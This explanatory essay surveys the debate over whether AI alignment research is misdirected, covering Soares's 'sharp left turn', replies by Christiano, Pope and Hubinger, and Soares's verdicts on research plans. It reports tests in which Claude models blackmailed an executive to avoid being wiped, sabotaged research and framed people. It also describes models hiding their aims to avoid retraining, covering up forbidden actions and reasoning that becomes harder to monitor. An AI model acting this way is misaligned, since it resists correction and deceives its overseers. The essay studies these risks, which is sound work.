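# The charge that AI alignment research is incompetent and misdirected, and the replies to it

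## Who made the charges, and against whom

AI alignment is the branch of research that tries to make an AI system pursue what its developers intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. This is difficult because developers shape a modern model's behaviour indirectly, by adjusting billions of numbers inside a neural network until its outputs score well on some measure. Good scores show that the outputs were acceptable in the cases tried, but they are weak evidence of what the network would do in a very different situation or with much greater abilities. A model that behaved well only because it was being tested could earn the same scores as one that shared its developers' aims.

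The alignment field consists of people working in AI laboratories, nonprofits, universities and government institutes. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares charged that the field was making no real progress and mostly avoided the problem that mattered. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organisations. Yudkowsky had co-founded it and had been writing about the dangers of advanced AI for two decades, and Soares ran it at the time. Their most prominent opponent was Paul Christiano, who had a doctorate in learning theory and had led the language model alignment team at OpenAI before moving to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit (Filan, 2021).

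### The institute that made the charge

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000. According to MIRI (2024), they wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think that assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in existential risk. It began mathematical research in 2013 and a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the 2017 programme had "largely failed".

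MIRI said that little progress had been made relative to what was needed, "including at MIRI", and that most other work either did not address the core difficulties or assumed them away. In 2023 the institute therefore put policy and public communication ahead of research, with an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI as its main goal. MIRI's updates from 2026 include a memo on Chinese statements about AI governance and the launch of a news channel, AI StopWatch. Yudkowsky and Soares also wrote a bestseller for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a post for the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recalled that a member of Congress had held it up in the chamber that January.

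### Two kinds of alignment work

MIRI's mathematical research, known as agent foundations, is about what goals, agents and reasoning are, and is done largely without reference to any existing AI system. One of the problems it covers is the off switch. An agent that always picks the action with the highest expected score has a reason to keep people away from the switch if being switched off scores nothing. Suppose its designers add a reward for being switched off. If the reward is too small, the agent still has a reason to keep people away, and if it is too large, the agent has a reason to get itself switched off. A reward exactly equal to the score it would otherwise have got makes it indifferent, but then it has no reason to keep the switch working. MIRI's researchers looked for a formula for the agent's preferences that avoids these problems and so makes the agent corrigible, meaning willing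 to let its operators correct it or shut it down. By Yudkowsky's own account, they did not find one.

Prosaic alignment tries to align systems built with today's machine-learning methods, without first finding a new theory of minds. In his review of research plans, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares reproduced a small example from correspondence with the researcher Stuart Armstrong. Armstrong's group trained an image classifier on labelled pictures of faces with words written on them, in which the expression always matched the word. A classifier can get every such picture right by reading either the face or the word, so its score does not show which rule it has learned. The group then supplied unlabelled pictures in which the face and the word did not match. The program was supposed to detect that more than one rule fitted its labels and ask a person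 about a picture that would distinguish between them, such as a smiling face with SAD written on it. Armstrong planned to extend the method to language models and other kinds of system.

The division between the two does not exactly match the division between theory and experiment. ARC's best-known project, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), is about how to get a trained system to report what it knows, including things its operators cannot check. Much of that work is pen-and-paper argument, but it belongs on the prosaic side because it concerns systems produced by ordinary training.

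### The size of the accused field

The field was tiny in mid-2022. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* estimated that year that there were about 300 full-time equivalents in technical work and 100 in governance and other non-technical work. The technical people worked at the big laboratories (DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic), nonprofits such as ARC, Redwood Research and MIRI, and a few university groups. Some worked on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. Others worked on making models truthful, or on scalable oversight, the supervision of AI work that people cannot fully check unaided. Very few did what MIRI had hoped for. Soares estimated that three to six people were trying the kind of foundational work he favoured.

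The same author repeated the exercise in September 2025. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* gives about 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time equivalents, with the technical side growing at 21 per cent a year. At that pace the technical figure would pass 700 in late 2026. The numbers are rough because the author looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and research output and then made what the post calls an intuitive guess. The method also misses laboratory staff who work on safety part-time. One reader noticed that the estimates for past years rose with each revision, and inferred that the true technical figure for 2025 might be 50 to 100 per cent higher, or between 900 and 1,200. Government has also become a large employer. The UK AI Security Institute grew from dozens of staff to hundreds in two years, according to a 2026 announcement by the Cooperative AI Foundation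 (CAIF), though by no means all of them work on alignment.

Whether this growth helps depends on what the new people do. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that a billion dollars spent on the field would produce mostly noise, so on his view doubling the headcount does not answer the charge. Meanwhile, the AI companies have grown faster than the number of people trying to make their products safe. Another reader of the 2025 count cited OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000.

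### How the dispute came into the open

On 11 November 2021 MIRI (2021) published a partly redacted chat from that September between Yudkowsky and mostly anonymous guests. He called the situation "incredibly grim" and said that the field had made almost no progress and that he had no promising research ideas likely to change that. In more logs published over the winter, Yudkowsky argued with Christiano, Richard Ngo and other researchers about how hard alignment is and whether AI would improve steadily or in a sudden leap. MIRI deliberately left the transcripts raw, which makes them hard to read, but they are the fullest record of the two sides answering each other directly. The last of them, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, came out on 2 March 2022.

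A month later, on April Fools' Day, Yudkowsky posted an essay announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, so people should aim to improve its odds of survival slightly and take satisfaction in that. The date caused confusion, and a commenter later explained, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's endorsement, that the title and the final answer were jokes and the rest was serious.

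"AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" followed in June 2022. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Most of the list's 43 numbered points give technical reasons to expect that such a system would kill everyone. The last six criticize the alignment field itself, and most of the charges come from them.

Two replies appeared on 19 June. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) listed nineteen points of agreement and twenty-seven of disagreement. Ben Garfinkel, of the AI governance centre GovAI, mostly did not address the technical arguments. His *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022) argued that people should give Yudkowsky's forecasts no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. On 12 July Soares published his review of research plans, which directed the complaint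 at particular people and proposals rather than at the field in general.

### Five claims

Taken together, these writings make five accusations, and each needs its own evidence.

1. There is a hard problem at the centre of alignment. Soares means by this the problem of directing a system at a chosen goal so that the direction survives a large gain in capability. He expects a moment, the "sharp left turn", when abilities generalise widely and alignment does not. Yudkowsky adds that the first critical try, the first use of a system able to kill everyone if misaligned, allows no second attempt.
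2. Most research plans avoid that problem. They work on something easier, or they assume that the hard part will not arise.
3. The field cannot recognise progress. In Yudkowsky's phrase it lacks a "recognition function", a way to tell real advances from work that only looks like them, and its funders are no better placed.
4. Its members lack the necessary ability. Yudkowsky thinks the crucial skill is noticing lethal difficulties without someone else pointing them out, and that hardly anyone has it.
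5. Nobody has a plan. A civilisation on course to survive would have a written one, he says, and every candidate he has seen has obvious holes.

Yudkowsky asserts all five, but some could be true and others false. Researchers could face a very hard problem and still work on it directly. Soares wrote that if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly unrelated approaches, each of which he expected to fail, he would start to think the odds were favourable. Able researchers could avoid the problem because easier questions bring publications and grants. Yudkowsky offers that explanation just before suggesting that researchers lack the ability, but if incentives explain the avoidance, it is not evidence of inability. Researchers with sound judgement about results might still have no plan for getting those results into the systems that companies build. Others might have a detailed plan but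 no way to tell whether it was working.

The only real dependence is in the charge that most plans do not address Soares's hard problem, which is a criticism only if that problem exists.

The participants combine these positions in different ways. Soares holds that the problem is real and neglected, yet he calls it only "normally hard" and describes the researchers whose plans he criticises as commendable. His forecast was "death by problem not assailed", which is a charge about effort and direction more than about talent. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, whose author rejects Yudkowsky's general pessimism, similarly argues that alignment research is not on track. Unlike Soares, it is optimistic about the outcome, because it holds that ordinary machine-learning science can solve the problem.

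Christiano separates the charges most thoroughly, accepting some and rejecting others. He agrees that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, partly because people drift toward whatever is tractable, and that relatively few researchers focus effectively on the most important problems. He thinks "we mostly don't know how hard the problem is", since society has put so little effort into it. He expects experiments to teach researchers a good deal before any critical try, which bears on whether they can recognise progress. He rejects outright the claim about researchers' ability, citing ARC's report on ELK, which he thinks covers at least ten difficulties as serious as the twenty or so technical ones in Yudkowsky's list. He grants that no current plan is especially likely to work without a lot of revision, but sees no reason to accept Yudkowsky's picture of what a plan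 should look like.

In a December 2023 review of Christiano's reply, Vanessa Kosoy, a theorist whose work MIRI has partly funded, divided the field into "Prosers" and "Poets". The division is a rough guide to where the many other participants stood. Prosers (the name comes from prosaic alignment) tend to be more hopeful, expect AI to advance gradually, and want to reproduce problems in the laboratory and iterate. Poets are gloomier, expect sudden jumps, and put more trust in theory that solves problems before they appear in existing systems. Kosoy put Christiano and most safety staff in industry among the Prosers, and MIRI and the agent foundations researchers among the Poets, but noted that few people fit either type perfectly.

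Yudkowsky objected to his placement, replying that he did not believe solutions on paper would work either and that humanity should stop and augment human intelligence before going any further. Kosoy amended the entry to "sort-of Poet". Yudkowsky was therefore not telling the field to drop its experiments and do MIRI's kind of mathematics instead. Kosoy, who is more optimistic, has carried on with the mathematics. ALTER (2026), the Israeli nonprofit that pays Kosoy's salary, reports funding for that research until about the end of 2027, some of it from British government bodies.

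## The problem that most researchers are said to avoid

Shortly before he reviewed other people's research plans in 2022, Soares described the problem he thought they were missing. His post *A central AI alignment problem* is about how to aim a very capable AI system at anything at all. He thinks this is harder than choosing what to aim it at. He writes that his view regularly surprises people, who often assume that the hard part of alignment is the moral question of what the system should value.

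One of Soares's examples deliberately has no moral content. Suppose developers want an AI to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is carbon atoms bonded in a regular lattice, so there is little room for argument about what counts, and the developers do not even need the system to accept correction. Soares thinks researchers have basically no idea how to build such a system. They could train one that was good at making diamond-like things in a great many training environments, but he expects that once its abilities grew far beyond those environments, it would "wander off and do some other thing", as humans did when they invented birth control. He would consider a system that predictably went on making diamond an enormous advance, because it would show that developers could keep a highly capable system directed at something they had chosen.

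### Why abilities should spread and goals should not

The argument starts from a forecast that a team will at some point train a system that generalises well enough outside its training to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and to threaten the world more or less single-handedly. The system would not need to have been trained on its most skilled feats, just as humans reached the moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering.

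Soares expects these abilities to arrive together because a reasoner can learn the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully from many different tasks. Those lessons rest on a simple logical structure, much as every fact about pooling and sharing out apples rests on the laws of arithmetic. Almost any demanding task therefore pushes a half-competent reasoner further in the same direction. He calls this an attractor well, like a bowl in which a ball rolls towards the bottom.

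Nothing similar fixes the system's goal. Good reasoning is as useful for making diamond as for curing disease or earning money, so a system can become a much better reasoner without moving towards any one of these aims. Soares calls the goal a free parameter. Training will leave the system with some goal, or with a bundle of tendencies that happened to score well, but nothing pulls it towards the goal its developers intended as strongly as towards good reasoning.

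He then tells a story to explain why the safeguards would fail together. An imaginary company, OpenMind, trains its systems in video games and simulated worlds. The systems pursue objectives that the operators describe in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft, and answer moral questions as well as any others. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system becomes far more capable. Its training against convincing itself that bad outcomes are unlikely still holds, because accurate reasoning supports it, but its training to accept shutdown does not, because a good planner can work out that it will achieve very little once it is off. Similar reasoning counts against keeping its impact low, and against being honest with its operators whenever a lie would help. OpenMind had installed these safeguards separately, but the system's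 new ability to work out what serves a goal undermines them all.

The problem that most researchers are said to avoid is the sharp left turn. It does not require an AI to rewrite its own code, since humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

Soares's main evidence that this can happen is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants. The apes could not reason about descendants, so selection worked through hunger and sexual desire, which were adequate substitutes. Humans later understood reproductive fitness but did not adopt it as their goal. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about fitness.

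### Whether there has to be a jump

Christiano argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that no foreseeable way of building AI would require alignment to carry over from low intelligence to high in one drastic step, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually rises. Before any system can design molecular nanotechnology, he says, an earlier one will have done something slightly less impressive. A system could not easily hide its abilities in the meantime, because training selects against systems that fail to do impressive things. He still thinks that AI could go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition within years, and possibly months, but that researchers would have intermediate systems to learn from and correct along the way.

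Soares answers that a continuous process can still produce a sudden result. Natural selection ran without interruption, yet the records for how fast, how high and with how much cargo an animal can travel rose sharply once humans started building machines. In an imagined exchange with the researcher Vivek Hebbar, Soares considers the idea that each training step makes a system both slightly more capable and slightly better behaved. He replies that he expects many of the important gains to come from outside training, just as humans hold much of their modern ability in culture and textbooks rather than in their genes. A system that gained abilities this way would not also be taught what to aim for. If he is right, gradual training offers less protection than Christiano expects.

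The most detailed attack on the argument also begins with the comparison with culture. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the human leap to a peculiarity of evolution. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a twenty-year generation, while the species' genes update once. In other animals, Pope argues, everything an individual has learned is lost when it dies, but humans pass some of it on. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns survives in its culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

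So brains could improve smoothly for a long time with little visible effect, until culture removed the bottleneck. Pope sees no comparable bottleneck in AI. Developers spend most of their computing on a single large training run. They don't train a model for billions of steps, delete it, and then slightly adjust the design of the next. Researchers have tried putting one learning process inside another, but in the example Pope cites, the inner process used only 10 to 40 times as much computing as the outer one, and later work got about the same performance with almost none of the inner process.

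He makes a related complaint about the condom example, in which Soares treats modern humans as a system that evolution trained in one environment and released into another. He argues that each person's brain learns from birth in its own surroundings, so somebody who grows up with contraception is a new training run on different data. We can therefore learn little from the gap between human desires and reproductive fitness about how one trained AI would behave when its circumstances changed.

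In 2022 Soares had already listed a short version of the point about culture among the usual responses to his view. He declined to argue, remarking that failing to believe in the hard problem is a sure way to avoid tackling it. That is true, but it gives people who doubt the problem no reason to believe in it.

A reply from outside MIRI, *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects to the breadth of Pope's conclusion that nobody should cite evolution when forecasting AI development. Most arguments from precedent would have to be discarded if a precedent became worthless whenever its mechanism was understood and did not directly apply. A commenter on Pope's post pointed out that humans made another leap, to complex farming societies, long after culture had begun, and one bottleneck does not obviously explain both leaps. These are fair objections to a sweeping title,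 but they do not fix the original inference. Someone who argues from evolution still has to say what it has in common with AI development that would produce the leap.

Pope accepts that AI could advance very fast by other routes. AIs might speed up AI research or gather their own new training data. The data route worries him more, because strange feedback loops could carry a system away from human values. This is fairly close to Soares's concern about abilities that come from outside the developers' training. Pope still expects alignment to survive in most cases. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, such as better rules for scaling up models. He expects none of the advances to interfere catastrophically with any technique except interpretability, whose methods may depend on the details of a model's internal structure.

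### Breeding instead of natural selection

The condom example is relevant only if training an AI is like natural selection. Christiano thinks the resemblance is weak because developers, like animal breeders, can deliberately shape what they are training. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have both traits across the whole present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly humans had carefully run the breeding programme throughout, it might have kept working until human abilities were very far beyond today's. He allows that it would plausibly fail at some point, so the analogy does not show that alignment is safe at every level of ability, but it does weaken the presumption that alignment fails as soon as abilities start to grow rapidly.

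Yudkowsky and Soares went on using the example of natural selection and condoms in their 2025 book, and *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* renewed the objection in response. (Gradient descent adjusts a network's numbers step by step during training.) A MIRI staff member, who stressed that neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had approved the answer, replied with an example about tigers. Tigers look bright orange to humans, but their prey are bad at telling orange from green, so selection for camouflage never acted on the difference. Likewise, developers shape only what their tests can detect, and everything else is free to vary. Dog breeders have had this trouble too, producing pugs and bulldogs that looked the way they wanted but had difficulty breathing.

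A critic answered that the untested traits of a neural network do not vary so freely. Training tends to find simple rules that fit the data, and developers can supply billions of examples. The outcome then depends on whether the simplest rule that fits those examples is the one the developers intended. The staff member accepted that this tendency exists but thought it too weak to rely on. Experiments on trained networks might settle how strong it is, but facts about dogs and tigers will not.

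### Alignment training in unfamiliar situations

Researchers can measure in existing models whether good behaviour carries over to new situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using a failure found in Claude 4, then the company's newest family of models. Their tests gave a model tools in a fictional scenario where doing something plainly wrong would protect it or advance its goal. In one test, the model reads a company's email and learns that an executive named Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. Models sometimes blackmailed him.

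Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat. That had been enough while people mostly used the models for chatting, but it left a gap once the models could act through tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude then relied on what it had learned about AIs from its original training text, including science fiction. This matches, on a small scale, the pattern Soares predicts, in which a model's abilities extend to a new kind of work but its good behaviour does not fully follow. Here, though, the developers caught the problem in testing and could work on it.

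Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time, averaged over scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. The team tried the obvious remedy of training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a very similar temptation, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. With new transcripts in which the assistant was more likely to reason openly about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent when they used nearly three times as much material.

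A low score of this kind might still mean only that the model had learned to resist one type of temptation. So Kutasov and colleagues made a training set in which the user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Three million tokens of it (a token is a word or part of a word) worked as well as 85 million tokens of material that resembled the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated audit. In another experiment, training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefit of the constitution documents survived later reinforcement learning (training by reward), but that training rewarded harmless behaviour and so did not conflict with what the documents taught.

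A model that scores well on safety tests can still misbehave in other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the tests, and its blackmail rate dropped almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods.

These results are good evidence against the view that alignment training can teach only surface habits. But Soares's prediction is about what happens when a model's abilities leap, and the models in these experiments met new situations with roughly the abilities they already had. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, come a little closer to testing his prediction. They had AI agents develop training methods against ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy,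 and the best methods remained effective on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had worked on. This is encouraging for a company that wants to reuse a method on its next model, but it does not show that a single system would keep its aims while growing far more capable than its trainers.

Anthropic published a less cheerful summary seven months after its *Teaching Claude Why*. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. This is consistent with the earlier measurements, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that some methods generalised well and others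 badly. They admit that they do not fully understand why their best methods work, which limits their ability to predict what the same methods will do elsewhere. Neither document reports the wholesale collapse that Soares expects after a leap. But if developers often cannot tell how well training will generalise between today's situations, they have little basis for confidence about how it will generalise to much stranger ones.

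### Why the hard part may still lie ahead

Evan Hubinger (2025) thinks well of current models but still worries about serious trouble ahead. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay he first wrote for colleagues at Anthropic, he calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". He would probably choose the values that Claude 3 Opus would reach on reflection over those that a median human would reach. His worry about the future does not depend on the evolution analogy or on a sudden leap.

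Hubinger thinks alignment has so far been manageable largely because people can still check a model's work. They can read a record of what the model did, decide whether it did anything wrong, retrain it and look again. When models do things too complicated for people to judge, developers will no longer have a reliable answer to train towards.

At the start of 2024, Hubinger described three ways in which training might produce a misaligned model, and estimated the probability of catastrophe from each. He put it at 5 to 10 per cent for simply training larger models to predict text, and has since lowered that to between 1 and 5 per cent. He put it at 10 to 15 per cent for reward training that accidentally brings out a misaligned character from among those a model can imitate. Developers have already seen mild cases of this, but the characters were easy to catch. Hubinger expects more capable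 models to imitate more sophisticated characters, including a superintelligent AI that knows how to hide its aims.

Hubinger's highest figure, 20 to 25 per cent, was for training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company. A system that has to make money over a long period does better if it gathers resources and influence and avoids being shut down, so the training rewards those tendencies. He expects enough of this training to produce a coherent agent with long-term goals. Most such agents would have a reason to pretend to share their developers' goals, because if the pretence succeeded, rewards for good results would no longer push their own goals to change. When he wrote, developers were doing little training of this kind, but he thought they were clearly heading towards it.

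The result resembles the one Soares fears, but ordinary training produces it step by step, so gradual progress alone does not protect against it. Christiano had accepted much of this mechanism in 2022, writing that beyond some level of ability an AI with almost any motive might score well in training to preserve its influence. The two sides agree more here than their argument over evolution suggests.

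One commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* thought it gave too little weight to the good news. The commenter argued that current systems have shown that intelligence does not always look like ruthless optimisation, and that reward training selects only slightly for the dangerous traits, so a great deal of training would be needed to overcome a benign starting point. That is a reasonable objection to Hubinger's percentages, and experiments could help establish how much training would be needed.

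One of the conditions that made the early failures easy to catch has weakened. Hubinger observed that misaligned models wrote out their bad reasoning while working through a problem. A year later, Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI had also reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

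### Evidence that may come too late

Soares foresaw that people would cite well-behaved models against him. He said in advance that if language models learned to answer moral questions as well as any others, he would not count this as much evidence either way. He also expected scores on alignment tests to improve before the sharp left turn and to give people a false sense of security. He conceded that this made his view inconvenient to test. He wrote that sceptics were liable to remain sceptical until it was too late, because most of the advance warning he expected was "evidence that we've already seen".

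A theory with that property can still be true, since some dangers give little warning. But an observation favours a theory over its rivals only if the theory made that observation more likely than they did. If everyone expects models to behave mostly well before the turn, with an occasional case of blackmail, then neither the good behaviour nor the blackmail is evidence for or against Soares's theory. Anyone who dismisses *Teaching Claude Why* on these grounds should also dismiss the failure it was meant to fix as evidence for his theory.

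The case for a sharp left turn must then rest mainly on the reasoning about attractor wells and the example of evolution, which are the points Christiano and Pope dispute. These are good enough reasons to take the possibility seriously, but not to be nearly certain of it.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) go further and complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers stories instead of evidence. The three run an AI company, so they have an interest in the answer. Their title is also a little too strong, because Soares did say that he might change his mind if there were a technical understanding of intelligence, or if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. He did not specify the thresholds and said only that he hoped to know them when he saw them. Nobody can say, then, whether AI passed one when the agents in Chen and colleagues'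 study produced better fixes for alignment failures than 28 experienced researchers did in up to eight hours.

Narrower versions of the claim are easier to test. Pope suggested choosing an alignment technique and a capability advance at random, then measuring whether the advance makes the technique less effective. Hubinger wants researchers to deliberately build models that reproduce the dangers of training on long tasks, which he thinks is probably feasible now. These experiments would not recreate a system far beyond human ability. But Soares's account would become more likely if abilities repeatedly generalised further than good behaviour and ordinary corrections kept failing to close the gap, and less likely if researchers looked hard for this pattern and did not find it.

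Soares's complaint about other researchers does not depend on catastrophe being nearly certain. If Hubinger's estimate of a 20 to 25 per cent chance of catastrophe by a single route is even roughly right, a field that spent most of its effort on other things would be making a serious mistake.

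## Soares's verdicts on particular research plans

In July 2022 Soares reviewed about a dozen proposals by other researchers. For each, he asked whether developers would know how to keep a highly capable system directed at a goal of their choosing if the work achieved everything its authors hoped for. He tried to judge this separately from the work's chance of success, and he was willing to credit work that was unlikely to succeed if it was aimed at the hard problem.

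Soares thought most of the proposals failed in one of two ways. Some would work only if the hard problem never arose, for example because a system gained all its abilities through training that its developers controlled. He called this assuming the problem away. Others were plans to get through the dangerous period without ever having to aim a very capable system, which he called routing around the problem. He was glad some people were trying this, but he did not count it as work on a solution.

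### Eliciting latent knowledge

Soares's verdict on ELK, ARC's project on getting a system to report what it knows, shows how he reasoned. A system that runs a chemical plant might work out that its next plan will break a valve and also freeze the gauge that would have shown the damage. Operators who could see only the gauge would approve the plan. ARC wants to train a second component, called a reporter, to answer a question about the valve truthfully, using what the system knows.

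Soares presented the case for ELK as an imaginary Ryan Greenblatt might make it, because Christiano had been on holiday when Soares last tried to understand it. In this version, developers train the reporter alongside the main system, and it alerts them as soon as the main system starts thinking about deception. A third system uses the reporter's answers to expose the bad behaviour so that further training can correct it. The hope is that if a training process can create an intelligence, a similar process can decode it.

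Soares then supposed that the main system takes the sharp left turn. Faults it had never detected in itself would suddenly matter, and the developers would have to remove them. He had two objections.

One concern was that training might no longer be able to correct the system. If the system had gained its new abilities by some route other than training, as humans gained theirs through culture, training against the bad behaviour might not fix it easily or quickly.

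The other was that the reporter might stop understanding the system. Soares compared this to scientists scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. The scientists decode the visual cortex and get a decent idea of what an animal is picturing, and their tools keep working as far as the primates. Then one primate invents an internal language and begins to reason about topology, and tools made for decoding pictures are of little use. A reporter could fail in the same way, just when the system's abilities began to extend far beyond its training.

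If the reporter did keep up, it would have to be able to decode an alien mind. Soares thought humanity would quite plausibly get that ability first from systems that had taken a sharp left turn. Developers would then have to keep the reporter accurate and willing to accept correction through its own sharp left turn, so they would still have to align a very capable system. He concluded that ELK mostly assumes the hard problem away, because it depends on abilities coming mainly from "the slow grind of gradient descent".

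### The other plans

The table gives each plan as Soares described it, which is not always how its author would.

| Plan | Verdict | Soares's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful AI (Owen Cotton-Barratt): train systems to be truthful, then ask them whether they are plotting anything | Misses the problem | Nothing suggests that truthfulness would survive the leap better than other trained traits, and truth is harder to define than diamond |
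| ELK (Christiano, Greenblatt) | Assumes it away | It relies on abilities coming mainly from training |
| AI services (Eric Drexler): split the work among narrow systems, none of which pursues goals of its own | Goes round it | The narrow systems would be too weak to matter, or one of them would contain the whole alignment problem |
| Evan Hubinger: find a training method that produces systems both capable and aligned, then publish it | Assumes it away | It adds further steps to a solution that nobody has |
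| Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah: train with an eye to misaligned goals and correct them as they appear | Does not engage with it | It offers no specific idea for keeping alignment when abilities leap |
| Vivek Hebbar: with a good enough measure of success, train until the system is capable and aligned | Assumes it away | Many abilities will come from outside training |
| Concept extrapolation (Stuart Armstrong): get systems to notice when several rules fit their training data | Small help | It is worth doing, but does not show how to direct a system at a concept in the first place |
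| Political agreement (Andrew Critch): get AI companies or governments to co-operate on safety | Goes round it | It is out of reach, and an alliance would still need a technical solution |
| Interpretability (Neel Nanda): learn to read what happens inside a network | Small help now, an attack if far more ambitious | Researchers are aiming at much easier targets than understanding and reshaping a new mind |
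| Natural abstractions (John Wentworth): find a common format that all minds use for concepts | Attacks it | Success would let people identify an alien mind's concepts and perhaps choose which it pursues |
| Work by Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy on the theory of minds | Attacks parts of it | It would reduce basic confusion about how to aim minds, though at the recent pace it could take a century |

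Of these plans, Soares liked natural abstractions best, although he did not expect it to work. Wentworth suspects that the world itself largely determines which concepts are useful, so very different minds end up with similar ones. If he is right, researchers who understood the mathematics behind this might be able to find an AI's concept of diamond even after the AI had rethought its physics. Soares doubted the hypothesis, but he thought it at least addressed a system that had already made the leap in capabilities.

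Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, asked why Soares did not give the same credit to Drexler, who had proposed a special language for AI systems to use. Soares answered that Drexler wanted a language expressive enough for narrow systems to help people, but too limited to make them dangerous. He thought this might remove the need to aim a general system, but would not show anyone how to do it. He also expected somebody else to build a general system before the narrow ones had made the world safe.

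Soares did not apply his test evenly. If ELK succeeded by its own standards, developers would have a reporter that kept up with the system, and his objections are mostly reasons to think they would not get one. He wrote that a highly capable system that predictably answered its operators truthfully would be an enormous advance, so truthful AI would pass if only the results of success mattered. He seems to have also wanted a proposal to offer some idea of why a system's direction would survive a leap in its abilities. Wentworth had such an idea and, as far as Soares could tell, Cotton-Barratt did not. Asking for one is sensible, but it requires judging whether the idea is any good, and Soares and the researchers he criticised disagreed about that.

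### Were the descriptions fair?

Most of the dialogues are imaginary. Soares warned that he was probably misunderstanding some plans or making them sound stupider than they were. He had shown a few dialogues to the people in them, which delayed publication, and did not get feedback from most of the others. The part on Armstrong is an exception. Soares could not understand Armstrong's position from his published work, so he showed a draft to Armstrong and his colleague Rebecca Gorman, who asked him to use real quotations.

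Some of the researchers Soares described corrected him in the comments. Soares wrote that Wentworth admitted he was now mostly trying to describe human values and was therefore hardly working on the promising part of his own plan. Wentworth replied that this had only come up in one conversation, and that he was spending most of his time on how trained systems represent concepts, which is the work Soares wanted him to do.

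Soares and Armstrong had a misunderstanding even though the quotations were real. Soares summed up part of Armstrong's plan as getting image classifiers to ask people about ambiguous pictures. Armstrong answered that he had repeatedly tried to play this part down. He mainly wanted a system to generate several interpretations of what its training had rewarded, including at least one that humans could survive if the system acted on it.

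Another commenter wrote that they would be embarrassed to criticise imaginary paraphrases when the researchers had published work to quote. Relying on such paraphrases is a serious fault in a post that tries to show how a whole field is misdirected. But the corrections do not overturn the general complaint. Wentworth's correction only improves the standing of a plan Soares already liked, and several of the people Soares criticised agreed that they were not working on his problem.

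Soares was not contemptuous of any of them. He rejected the idea that someone who makes a poor attempt at the problem is more to blame than someone who never tries, and said he had tried for a few years himself and failed. He "full-throatedly" endorsed more work on interpretability. While making his list, he was slightly and pleasantly surprised by how many directions had something to do with the hard problem.

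Soares counted nine or more approaches that assumed the problem away or avoided it, two that offered a small gain in safety if somebody else solved it, and four or five that addressed some part of it. MIRI supported about three of those four or five. Soares explained that this was no coincidence, because MIRI funds, or offers to fund, almost everyone whose work he sees as both original and relevant to the problem. MIRI's funding is therefore not independent evidence in favour of these approaches.

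### A problem that nobody attacks

A list of plans doesn't show how many people are working on each one. Soares thought that the large majority of the field's hours were going in other directions. He wrote that many newcomers studied some quirk of current systems and called it alignment, that a few worked on making AI more capable so that they could stay close to important developments, and that very few tried the hard problem.

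This is why he predicted death from a problem nobody had attacked rather than one too hard to solve. He compared the field to pandemic preparedness experts who ignored the worst diseases and spent most of their effort persuading people to eat better to strengthen their immune systems. Better diets would do some good, and he was likewise happy for some researchers to work on contingency plans, but he complained that almost nobody was working on the main plan.

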